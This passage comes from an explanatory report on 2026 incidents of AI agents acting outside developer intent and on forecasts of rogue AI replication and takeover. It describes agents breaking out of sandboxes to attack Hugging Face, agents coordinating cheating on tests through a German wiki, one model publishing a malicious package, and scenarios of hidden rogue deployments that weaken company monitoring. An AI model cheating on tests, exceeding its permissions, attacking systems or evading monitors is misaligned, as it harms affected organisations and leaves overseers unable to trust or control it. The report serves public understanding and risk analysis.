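The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. OpenAI chose the period investigated and could remove confidential details from METR's text. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read most of the material, and warns that they made mistakes and may have overstated how impressive the coordination was. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. At least 96 of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. These problems cast little doubt on the overall course of events, which also matches Hugging Face's own timeline.

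### The German wiki

After the attack, researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen searched the open internet for other agents and published their findings on 4 September. They found that agents had taken over DSEWiki, a 25-year-old German site for software developers that had received only about ten edits in the previous two decades. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks.

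The agents chose the names themselves, and one agent may have used several names or shared one with others. So 3,700 is not a count of agents, let alone of agents active at the same time.

The agents had to find information on the web in timed rounds. They had much less time after the first round, and some got questions that others had already answered, according to *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, a report by the German news agency dpa. An answer left on the wiki could therefore save a later agent a lot of work. DCNews' *Mai mulţi agenţi AI autonomi au folosit un site "wiki" public* reports that the developers had meant the agents to read the web but not write on it.

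According to Willison's timeline, agents first posted on DSEWiki on 24 May, and a human moderator cleaned up on 2 June. Agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

In between, the agents and the wiki's administrator fought over the site. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that the administrator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. After five days at those rates, the wiki would have had 1,500 more pages than at the start, which would have taken the administrator another 15 days to delete. When agents noticed the deletions, they made backup copies. They also replaced the front page with their own links nine times, and the administrator restored it each time. This resembles the earlier case of defenders who can handle only a fixed number of intruders,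 except that each new page made the wiki more useful to agents without adding any agents.

Willison presumes the activity ended because OpenAI shut the agents down, but the training or test run could also have finished. In either case, the administrator's deletions didn't end the activity.

#### Did training pass on the location of the wiki?

Agents left answers and instructions for later agents, as noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* describes. Their tasks were short, so each agent probably did not last long, but its messages stayed until somebody deleted them. The wiki therefore served as a memory for a changing group of agents, much like the board at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) notes the same similarity.

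Willison asks how so many agents found this one obscure wiki. If OpenAI was training the model during this period, and agents that used the wiki scored better, training could have taught later versions where to look. Those versions would have inherited the wiki's location through their weights, within weeks instead of the months between major models.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check this yet. The four researchers saw only what the agents had written in public and could not tell whether the tasks were for training or testing. There is also some evidence for a simpler explanation, that separate agents with similar general knowledge could have arrived at the same type of site. When the researchers planned their own search, they asked Kimi K3, a model from another company, what sort of site might be open to agents in this way, and the software behind DSEWiki came second on one of its lists. It's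 less clear why the agents would have settled on the same site, unless a few found it first and others came across their messages.

#### Confirmed and suspected sites

OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were behind the activity on DSEWiki. According to dpa, OpenAI did not comment on the details but promised new rules for disclosing incidents that fall short of a conventional cyberattack. DCNews reports that OpenAI also said the wiki had nothing to do with the attack on Hugging Face.

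The evidence for other sites varies. Swarmchasers, a volunteer group, says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Most of these finds are only a handful of posts, and nobody has linked most of the sites to a particular company. The four researchers have added ten more sites to their report. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes several, including a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki with nearly 30 edits and text-sharing pages where agents exchanged over 100 messages about cancer statistics in Iowa. The three counts probably overlap, so their sum would overstate the total.

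Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, one of the volunteers, had his own AI agent search for odd names and phrases that the known agents had used. This works well for finding more of the same agents, but it would miss any that wrote differently or communicated in private. The true number of sites could therefore be higher than the volunteers' count, even if some of their finds turn out to be wrong.

In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported a larger case, in which agents it attributes to OpenAI edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent Wikimedia's servers millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026) stresses in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that this was not a successful hack, and that Wikimedia, not OpenAI, discovered the activity. Outsiders also uncovered the German wiki case. Unreported cases are therefore quite likely, especially on sites that nobody maintains.

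There is no evidence in any of these cases that agents set up further agents. The agents on the newly found sites had permission to use the web and did not have to break out to reach it, so the researchers think they were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore seems more likely to have launched many groups of agents, several of which independently found places to leave messages, than a single population that moved from site to site.

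### A malicious package and 122 test runs

In a smaller case, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that several of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

A worm could use a software library to reach many machines quickly, because people install packages themselves. But 15 is the number of systems that ran a piece of code, not the number of units. The case is much better evidence that an agent can get code onto strangers' machines than that it can reproduce there.

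The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 of its own test runs, so at most about 16% of runs had one. This figure is more useful than those in most incident reports because the institute knows how many runs it started. The volunteers who search the web for agents see only the ones that misbehaved, so they can't say how many behaved well. But "unsanctioned" covers a wide range of behaviour, and the 16% is not a rate of attempted replication.

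Agents from other companies have also used improvised message boards, according to the institute's incident report, which METR cites. The behavior is therefore probably not unique to one OpenAI model, although the companies may share training methods that encourage it.

### Were the agents "rogue"?

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that they were not. He says in Hürriyet Daily News that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do", that training had rewarded them for communicating, and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, calls the attack on Hugging Face negligence, even though he sits on an OpenAI advisory council.

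Larsen, one of the four researchers behind the wiki report, is much more pessimistic. He co-wrote the well-known forecast *AI 2027*, and he told Axios that misbehaviour this blatant and this clearly against the developers' intentions had come sooner than he and his co-authors expected.

There is evidence for both views. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which supports Misra's view. OpenAI's missing monitors support Guerrero-Saade's. But OpenAI had instructed the agents to use only one particular flaw, and they joined the attack even though their reasoning shows that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task.

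The disagreement is partly about what "misaligned" means. If training rewards behaviour that the developers did not intend, an agent can be misaligned precisely because it does what it was trained to do. OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop.

If the trouble was mainly negligence, better isolation and working monitors should largely end it, but if it was mainly misalignment, agents will keep finding new openings as companies close the old ones. The agents' quick return to leaving messages after the wipe on 6 July and the number of different sites they found both point towards misalignment. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, suggests that such escapes may become normal as models improve. But in the cases with good evidence about the controls, those controls were weak, so nobody has yet seen how these agents behave under strong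 ones. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), for example, acknowledges that the models in the attack were running under reduced safeguards.

None of the agents seems to have pursued spreading as an end in itself. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The agents at OpenAI were trying to get a passing score. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent may copy itself to achieve an ordinary goal, as some did in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, says an agent that bends the rules to finish a task might rent or hijack outside hardware and move there, where its developer couldn't switch it off.

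John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, considers this completely unrealistic for now, because the smartest models need huge data centres and very little hardware elsewhere could run them. He says he would worry more if there were evidence that such a model could replicate on other systems. The Palisade and worm experiments already provide some evidence that smaller open-weight models can. His objection still holds for a large closed model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that cooperated best in 2026 would also have been the hardest to run elsewhere.

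### The cases compared

The table excludes the autumn attacks on PHP and other software because people ran them and investigators did not report any agents that set up further agents. "None known" means that nobody has reported a new unit, though there may have been some that went unreported.

| Case | Who launched the agents | New units | Cooperation | What later agents inherited | What ended it |
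|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | Individual owners | None known | Mostly talk, with some coordinated spam | Old posts, with no measured effect | No single event; owners could stop their own agents |
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | About 700 agents in the attack, all from OpenAI's own batches | Extensive, with shared discoveries and divided work | Notes, mailboxes and signatures; perhaps a habit from training | Most agents stopped together for an unknown reason, and Hugging Face locked out the rest |
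| German wiki | OpenAI, as it has confirmed | None known | Shared answers and advice | Answers and instructions; perhaps the wiki's location, through training | Probably OpenAI stopping the agents or finishing the run |
| Other websites | OpenAI in some cases, according to researchers; often unknown | None known | Shared answers on some sites | Links and answers on some sites | Unclear |
| Anthropic package | People testing Anthropic's models | None known; 15 systems ran the package | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
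| UK test runs | UK AI Security Institute | None known | Improvised message boards, according to METR | Unclear | Unclear |

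## How the published forecasts reach their dates and numbers

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), published on 30 May 2025, is the most explicit forecast of spreading agents. It is a story with numbers in it, an alternative version of *AI 2027*, the scenario that Larsen co-wrote. In it, "rogue AIs" begin to multiply in mid-2026. Ånestrand uses the term for AI systems that copy themselves and run without human oversight, including those that still follow their original instructions but that nobody can control any more.

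### How the Rogue Replication Timeline gets its start date

Ånestrand's forecast reaches its mid-2026 date in two steps. First, a model that can copy itself across cloud servers without human control appears in early 2026. About six months later, somebody releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model, and people start launching it. Some launch it carelessly, while others deliberately instruct agents to replicate and give them some cryptocurrency to get started.

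The start date therefore depends on when the ability appears, how far open-weight models lag behind, and whether anyone will launch such an agent. The assumption that someone will launch one is the easiest to accept. Ånestrand mentions ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody gave destructive goals, apparently just to see what would happen.

A reader of the LessWrong copy of *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* doubted the scenario's release of an open-weight model. The reader argued that the leading AI company could test the model with its own stronger one, and would lobby for a law against such releases if it found that terrorists could adapt the model. Otherwise, the model would be harmless. But passing a law takes months, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

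### What the counts imply

Ånestrand forecasts about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026, about 1 million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by mid-2027. Of the November total, 70% exist to earn money, 20% conduct cyberwarfare for states, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% have destructive ones. He gives the detailed estimate in a separate "Rogue AI Count Forecast", but the growth rates can be roughly calculated from the three totals. The reconstruction below is new, and its inputs are not Ånestrand's.

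The botnet model from earlier, with new letters, is:

dN/dt = aN(1 − N/M) − μN

N is the number of rogue AIs, a is the number of copies each one adds per month while hardware is plentiful, M is the number that the available hardware could hold, and μ is the loss rate per month. Suppose a = 0.9, μ = 0.3 and M = 3 million. A rogue AI then lasts a little over three months on average, and the population levels off at M(1 − μ/a) = 2 million. Starting from 100,000 on 1 November 2026, the population reaches 1.03 million on 1 April 2027 and 1.73 million on 1 July. Both numbers are very close to the published figures.

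Extending the same curve backwards gives about 9,500 rogue AIs on 1 July 2026. The table starts from that point and shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | November 2026 | April 2027 | July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ånestrand's published counts | about 100,000 | about 1 million | 1.7 million |
| Reconstruction (a = 0.9, μ = 0.3) | 100,000 | 1.03 million | 1.73 million |
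| Slower copying (a = 0.6) | 31,000 | 130,000 | 284,000 |
| Higher losses (μ = 0.6) | 31,000 | 125,000 | 260,000 |

Cutting the copying rate by a third or doubling the loss rate makes the April population nearly 90% smaller. The two changes have almost the same effect because early growth depends on the difference between the copying rate (a) and the loss rate (μ), which falls from 0.6 to 0.3 either way. If the loss rate rose to 0.9, the population could not grow.

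For the same reason, we can't infer a realistic loss rate from the published counts. Other pairs of a and μ with a difference of 0.6 fit just as well if M changes to keep the ceiling at 2 million. Someone who expects agents to last a year and someone who expects them to last a month could both arrive at Ånestrand's totals, but they would disagree about what defenders should do.

The first few months are the hardest part to explain. At the reconstruction's rate, one rogue AI on 1 July would become only 11 by November. To reach 100,000 in those four months, the population would have to double every 7.4 days. Alternatively, people could launch thousands of agents at the start, which is closer to Ånestrand's story. Deployment would then account for a good part of the first 100,000, and the count would be weaker evidence about how fast agents copy themselves.

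A single agent might earn enough to keep itself running. At the dollar an hour that Qu and colleagues cite for a cheaper model, it needs $720 a month for inference, or about $1,370 if it also pays for the first month of 0.9 copies. The blog-writing agent in their paper reportedly brought in $200 a week, or roughly $870 a month, which would cover its own inference, though not the copies as well. But 1.7 million agents would need $1.2 billion a month in total, and the 70% that exist to earn money would be competing for the same customers and victims.

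By then most of them would also be running Agent-2, a fictional model that Ånestrand describes as very large, so a dollar an hour is probably too low. He seems to accept that the model's size limits the population. Another LessWrong reader thought he had underestimated how far rogue AIs would build up human followers. Ånestrand apparently replied that he had at first expected larger effects, but that Agent-2 is too big for the population to exceed "a few million instances at most".

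### The timeline against the events of 2026

The forecast date for the ability to replicate holds up fairly well. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, set up working copies of an open-weight model in 81% of Palisade's runs. But the machines in those runs had planted weaknesses and suitable hardware, while Ånestrand's forecast requires agents that can get cloud servers and keep them.

As far as anyone has reported, the first wave did not come, and by December 2026 no investigator had publicly confirmed a population of agents sustaining itself on outside hardware. The attack on Hugging Face happened in the forecast month, but OpenAI had launched all the agents in it and was running them on its own computers. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that rogue agents from four companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the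 United States and Australia during the year. These breaches wouldn't support Ånestrand's count, because a breach is not a new unit.

A few hundred self-copying agents might well have gone unnoticed, but this is much less likely for 100,000, most of them buying computing power and selling services. In the story, the public briefly panics and governments hastily assemble teams to hunt the agents down. The count for November 2026 is therefore almost certainly wrong, though it isn't clear which assumption failed. Perhaps open-weight models were still too weak for real networks, or nobody launched agents with enough money. People may also have launched some agents that died out.

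The later parts of the timeline are less well supported. In October 2027, a much more capable model called Agent-4 escapes from its developer. Ånestrand prepared for this part with *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, which compares several scenarios in which AIs replicate freely. He says there that he is not trying to work out what is most plausible. Agreement among such scenarios would mainly show that their authors had similar ideas.

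### Amodei's six to twelve months

Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. In a passage quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

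The window runs from March to September 2027. Amodei is describing what a swarm might be able to do by then, and he gives no probability that one will try. News reports tended to make the forecast sound more definite. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) opens by mentioning only the nearer end of the range, "within half a year".

Amodei cites the attack on Hugging Face, in which he thinks the agents behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", and says that AI capabilities are improving at an accelerating rate. He then imagines a swarm that is more capable but similarly misaligned. In June, he had written only that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind" the risks to cybersecurity. Between the two essays, OpenAI disclosed the attack and METR published its investigation, which may be why the later warning has a date.

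Amodei's warning omits nearly all the inputs to Crawley and Tanaka's equations. He gives no starting size, growth rate or loss rate, and he doesn't explain where the botnet would run its models. Sabin (2026) also notes in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Amodei provided few specifics.

Speed of spread is probably not the weak point. Suppose 700 agents, the number that took part in the Hugging Face attack, set out to take over 42.3 million systems, the number of vulnerable PHP services that Censys counted in October. To finish in six months, they would need to double about 16 times, or once every 11 or 12 days. An ordinary worm could easily keep up that pace if it had a way into the machines. Mirai doubled every 75 minutes early on.

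The computing power a swarm needs depends on what each captured machine does. If every machine has to run its own model, few are powerful enough. But a few hundred agents could instead direct an ordinary botnet of millions of hacked devices, which would need very little inference. Amodei's phrase "persistent botnet" could describe either arrangement. The agent-directed botnet would not be a population explosion in Crawley and Tanaka's sense, because the number of active agents would barely change.

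#### What security experts object to

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the mobile security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the entire internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive. The internet runs on many different networks and technologies, so a single takeover is hard to picture. But an agent that writes new code for each device would have less trouble with this variety than a conventional worm would.

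Dhamani makes a stronger point when she asks what "take over" would mean in practice. Kimwolf held around two million devices, and nobody would say that its operators had taken over the internet. But a few systems can matter a great deal. Hürriyet Daily News reports that in 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity company, with no botnet involved, grounded flights and disrupted banks, hospitals and government offices around the world.

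The damage in Amodei's warning could therefore happen without the takeover, as Rahul Madduluri, chief technology officer of the security company Doppel, argues in Sabin's article. He thinks persistent swarms could cause many billions of dollars in damage today by compromising just a few widely used software providers. His view supports Amodei's on the scale of the harm, but he describes a different mechanism, which defenders would prepare for differently.

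Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, calls the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched". He complains that people can invent endless science-fiction plots if they never have to show how the concept would become reality. This criticism of the warning is fair, because it doesn't explain how an attack that ran on OpenAI's computers would lead to control of everybody else's computers.

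Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, has the most specific objection. He argues that a swarm always needs a model, and either a provider can cut off access to it or the attackers have to pay to run it. Lee calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Stolen hardware weakens this constraint somewhat, because someone else pays. And if a few hundred agents ran an ordinary botnet, their running costs would be too low to limit them much.

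Critics might dismiss the attack as one company's failure, so Amodei points out that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He gives no comparable answer to objections in his warning about hardware. His company's October study of cheap devices partly fills this gap by extrapolating that small models may be capable enough by the end of 2026.

The AI as Normal Technology essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It expresses cautious optimism that control can keep up with capability if companies invest in it. Amodei imagines a swarm that is more capable than the agents in that attack and just as misaligned. For such a swarm to cause a catastrophe, companies' controls would also have to improve too slowly. That might happen,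 but it depends partly on whether people act on warnings like his.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". Tom's Guide treats this as agreement with Amodei's words in general. In his reply, Altman endorsed the policy and the use of independent evaluators but didn't mention the 6 to 12 months.

By December 2026, the window had not opened, so the forecast was still untested. But it was already affecting how people interpreted the news. In November, technical failures hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible, but said he was 98% certain the failures were not cyberattacks. Investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage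 of network capacity.

### Cotra's rogue deployment inside an AI company

Ajeya Cotra studies loss of control at METR and co-wrote the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In late August 2026 she wrote on Substack, in a passage quoted by Platformer, that leading agents "will likely be capable of establishing such a rogue deployment in six months", which means around the end of February 2027. She was referring to a covert and persistent deployment, and the agents wouldn't have to leave the company that made them.

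METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Its researchers, who had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had already estimated how close agents were to starting one. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months.

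This gives Cotra a better starting point than the other forecasters have. Her second input is how much AI cheating has recently escalated. Six months before the attack, the typical public example was a single agent that edited a test or found the answers. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days to cheat on a test. She argues that another jump of that size could make agents try very hard to maintain a hidden deployment, and she expects their abilities to keep improving quickly.

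Two points are weak evidence of a trend, particularly when one is the most extreme incident anyone has published. Cotra also gives no numerical probability and no measure of how well agents can hide. Still, her forecast needs far fewer assumptions than Amodei's. The agents would already be running on some of the best hardware in the world, and they wouldn't need to break into strangers' machines or recruit a critical population. Lee's point about paying for computing power doesn't apply, because their developer would be paying for it.

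The company could still cut the agents off, but only if it notices them. In July, OpenAI did not discover what its agents had done until the 19th, although they had made little effort to hide from people. A company with poor monitoring could therefore host a lasting rogue deployment even if agents don't improve, while very good monitoring might stop much more capable agents. The forecast is about agents' abilities, but whether a rogue deployment lasts will depend at least as much on how well companies monitor their systems.

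Cotra gives no date for an AI takeover, though readers could easily misread the six months as one. In the same essay, she writes that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", which is her impression of how serious it was, not a measurement. On 30 August she expanded the essay to explain how a takeover might follow. The hidden agents would bring in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, while people handed them more and more of the work.

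No company had announced a deployment of this kind by December 2026, a little over halfway through Cotra's six months. This is weaker evidence than the absence of 100,000 rogue AIs, because a successful deployment of this kind would be secret by definition. OpenAI's September decision to pause training of its most advanced models, which the Harvard Gazette also mentions, could delay the improvements she was counting on.

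### Prince's thousandfold traffic

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, predicts that automated traffic will be a thousand times human traffic, possibly within five years. He made this version of the prediction in an interview on the podcast Decoder in September 2026, according to Rijo's *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human* (2026). Cloudflare's finance chief had made a similar prediction on an earnings call in August, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026).

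Prince is predicting traffic, so his forecast does not imply a thousand agents for every person. Dutchcowboys' *Volgend jaar zijn er meer AI-bots op het internet dan mensen* reports his estimate that a shopper might visit five websites, while an agent with the same task would visit 1,000 to 5,000, or 200 to 1,000 times as many. At the upper end, agent traffic would reach a thousand times the human level if agents did only as many such tasks as people do now, so Prince could be right with about one agent per person, or fewer.

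Prince's total also includes programs that are not agents, such as crawlers that collect pages to train a model but could never set up copies of themselves. The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO says the web's future is "pay to crawl"* quotes data in which bots made 57.4% of web requests and people made 42.6%, and reports Prince's view that "bot", "crawler" and "agent" all mean the same thing.

According to Teknófilo's *Cloudflare prevé 1.000 veces más tráfico de bots que de personas*, the forecast's main assumptions are that human traffic stays about level while traffic from agents and programs that gather training data keeps growing. In the June figures, the ratio of bot to human traffic was 57.4/42.6, or about 1.35. To reach 1,000 in five years, the ratio has to rise 742-fold, nearly quadrupling every year or doubling about every six months.

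Prince's changing forecasts give some support to fast growth. In November 2025 he expected bots to overtake people in the second half of 2027. In March 2026 he moved this to the first half of 2027, and in May his staff told him it had already happened. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) adds that agents are the fastest-growing part of the traffic. But passing 50% early takes only modest growth, so it is weak evidence for the nine or ten further doublings needed to reach a ratio of 1,000. At the much slower rate in Imperva's figures, which measure a different set of websites, reaching that ratio would take about 80 years.

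Prince's business is also a reason to treat his forecast with caution. Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026) describes how Cloudflare lets websites block automated visitors or charge them. Prince suggests that agents could make a tiny payment each time they access something. If that worked, an agent with a budget would have reason to visit 50 shops instead of 5,000, so the payments could make his forecast wrong.

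The forecast's deadline is 2031, but it can be tested sooner. If the ratio grows at a steady rate, bots should make about 83% of web requests by the middle of 2027.

### Why the forecasts can't be averaged

These forecasts can't be combined into a single date for the population explosion because they predict different things. Ånestrand predicts a number of rogue AIs, Amodei what a swarm could do, Cotra what agents could hide inside a company, and Prince a ratio of web requests. Any of them could come true without the others. For example, Prince would be right if companies filled the web with obedient shopping agents, even if no agent ever copied itself, and Cotra could be right about agents that never leave their developer's data centre.

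The forecasts also share evidence, so they don't independently support their common worry. Amodei and Cotra both treat the Hugging Face attack as central, and Cotra helped investigate it. If that attack turned out to be unusually easy to prevent, both forecasts would lose much of their support.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, refers to the same attack in a newer forecast. In lectures in November 2026, reproduced in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he compares the attack to the early stages of an AI takeover. He thinks an out-of-control swarm could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports odds of one in three that AI powerful enough to do so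 will exist within a year, assuming nobody slows development down. This forecast is easier to assess than Amodei's "could" because it states a probability and a condition, but it concerns superintelligence, and the agents in the replication experiments were far less capable.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects more broadly to forecasts of AI catastrophe. Its two authors claim no special knowledge of AI. They have spent much of their careers arguing against predictions of environmental doom, and they want readers to examine the pathways, assumptions and mathematics behind claims that look precise. Ånestrand's count for November was wrong, but his forecast is still better than Amodei's by this standard. He described who would launch the agents, how they would pay for computing power and what would limit their numbers, so readers can see where he might have gone wrong.

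The vaguer warnings have a decent defence. Nobody could fill in the numbers yet, and waiting for measurements could mean waiting until a population of agents exists. Amodei was also arguing for a policy, and a small chance of enormous damage may be enough to justify precautions. If so, the estimate of six to twelve months should matter little to the argument, because someone who thinks the danger is two years away could support the same precautions.

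The table compares what each forecaster assumes about the quantities that decide whether a population grows.

| Forecast | Growth | Losses | Hardware | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ånestrand: 1.7 million rogue AIs by mid-2027 | Exponential at first, then slowing | Governments shut down the most harmful first | Mostly bought computing power; model size limits the total to a few million | Some agents work together, but growth doesn't depend on it |
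| Amodei: a swarm able to take over the internet by March to September 2027 | Faster progress in capabilities; no rate for the number of agents | None stated | None stated | Yes, as in the Hugging Face attack |
| Cotra: agents able to set up a lasting rogue deployment by about February 2027 | Rapid progress in capabilities; no population size | The agents evade the company's attempts to find them; no rate | The AI company's own computers | Yes, on a larger scale than in July |
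| Prince: automated traffic at 1,000 times human traffic by about 2031 | Automated traffic grows while human traffic stays level | None stated | More infrastructure, which someone has to finance | None stated |
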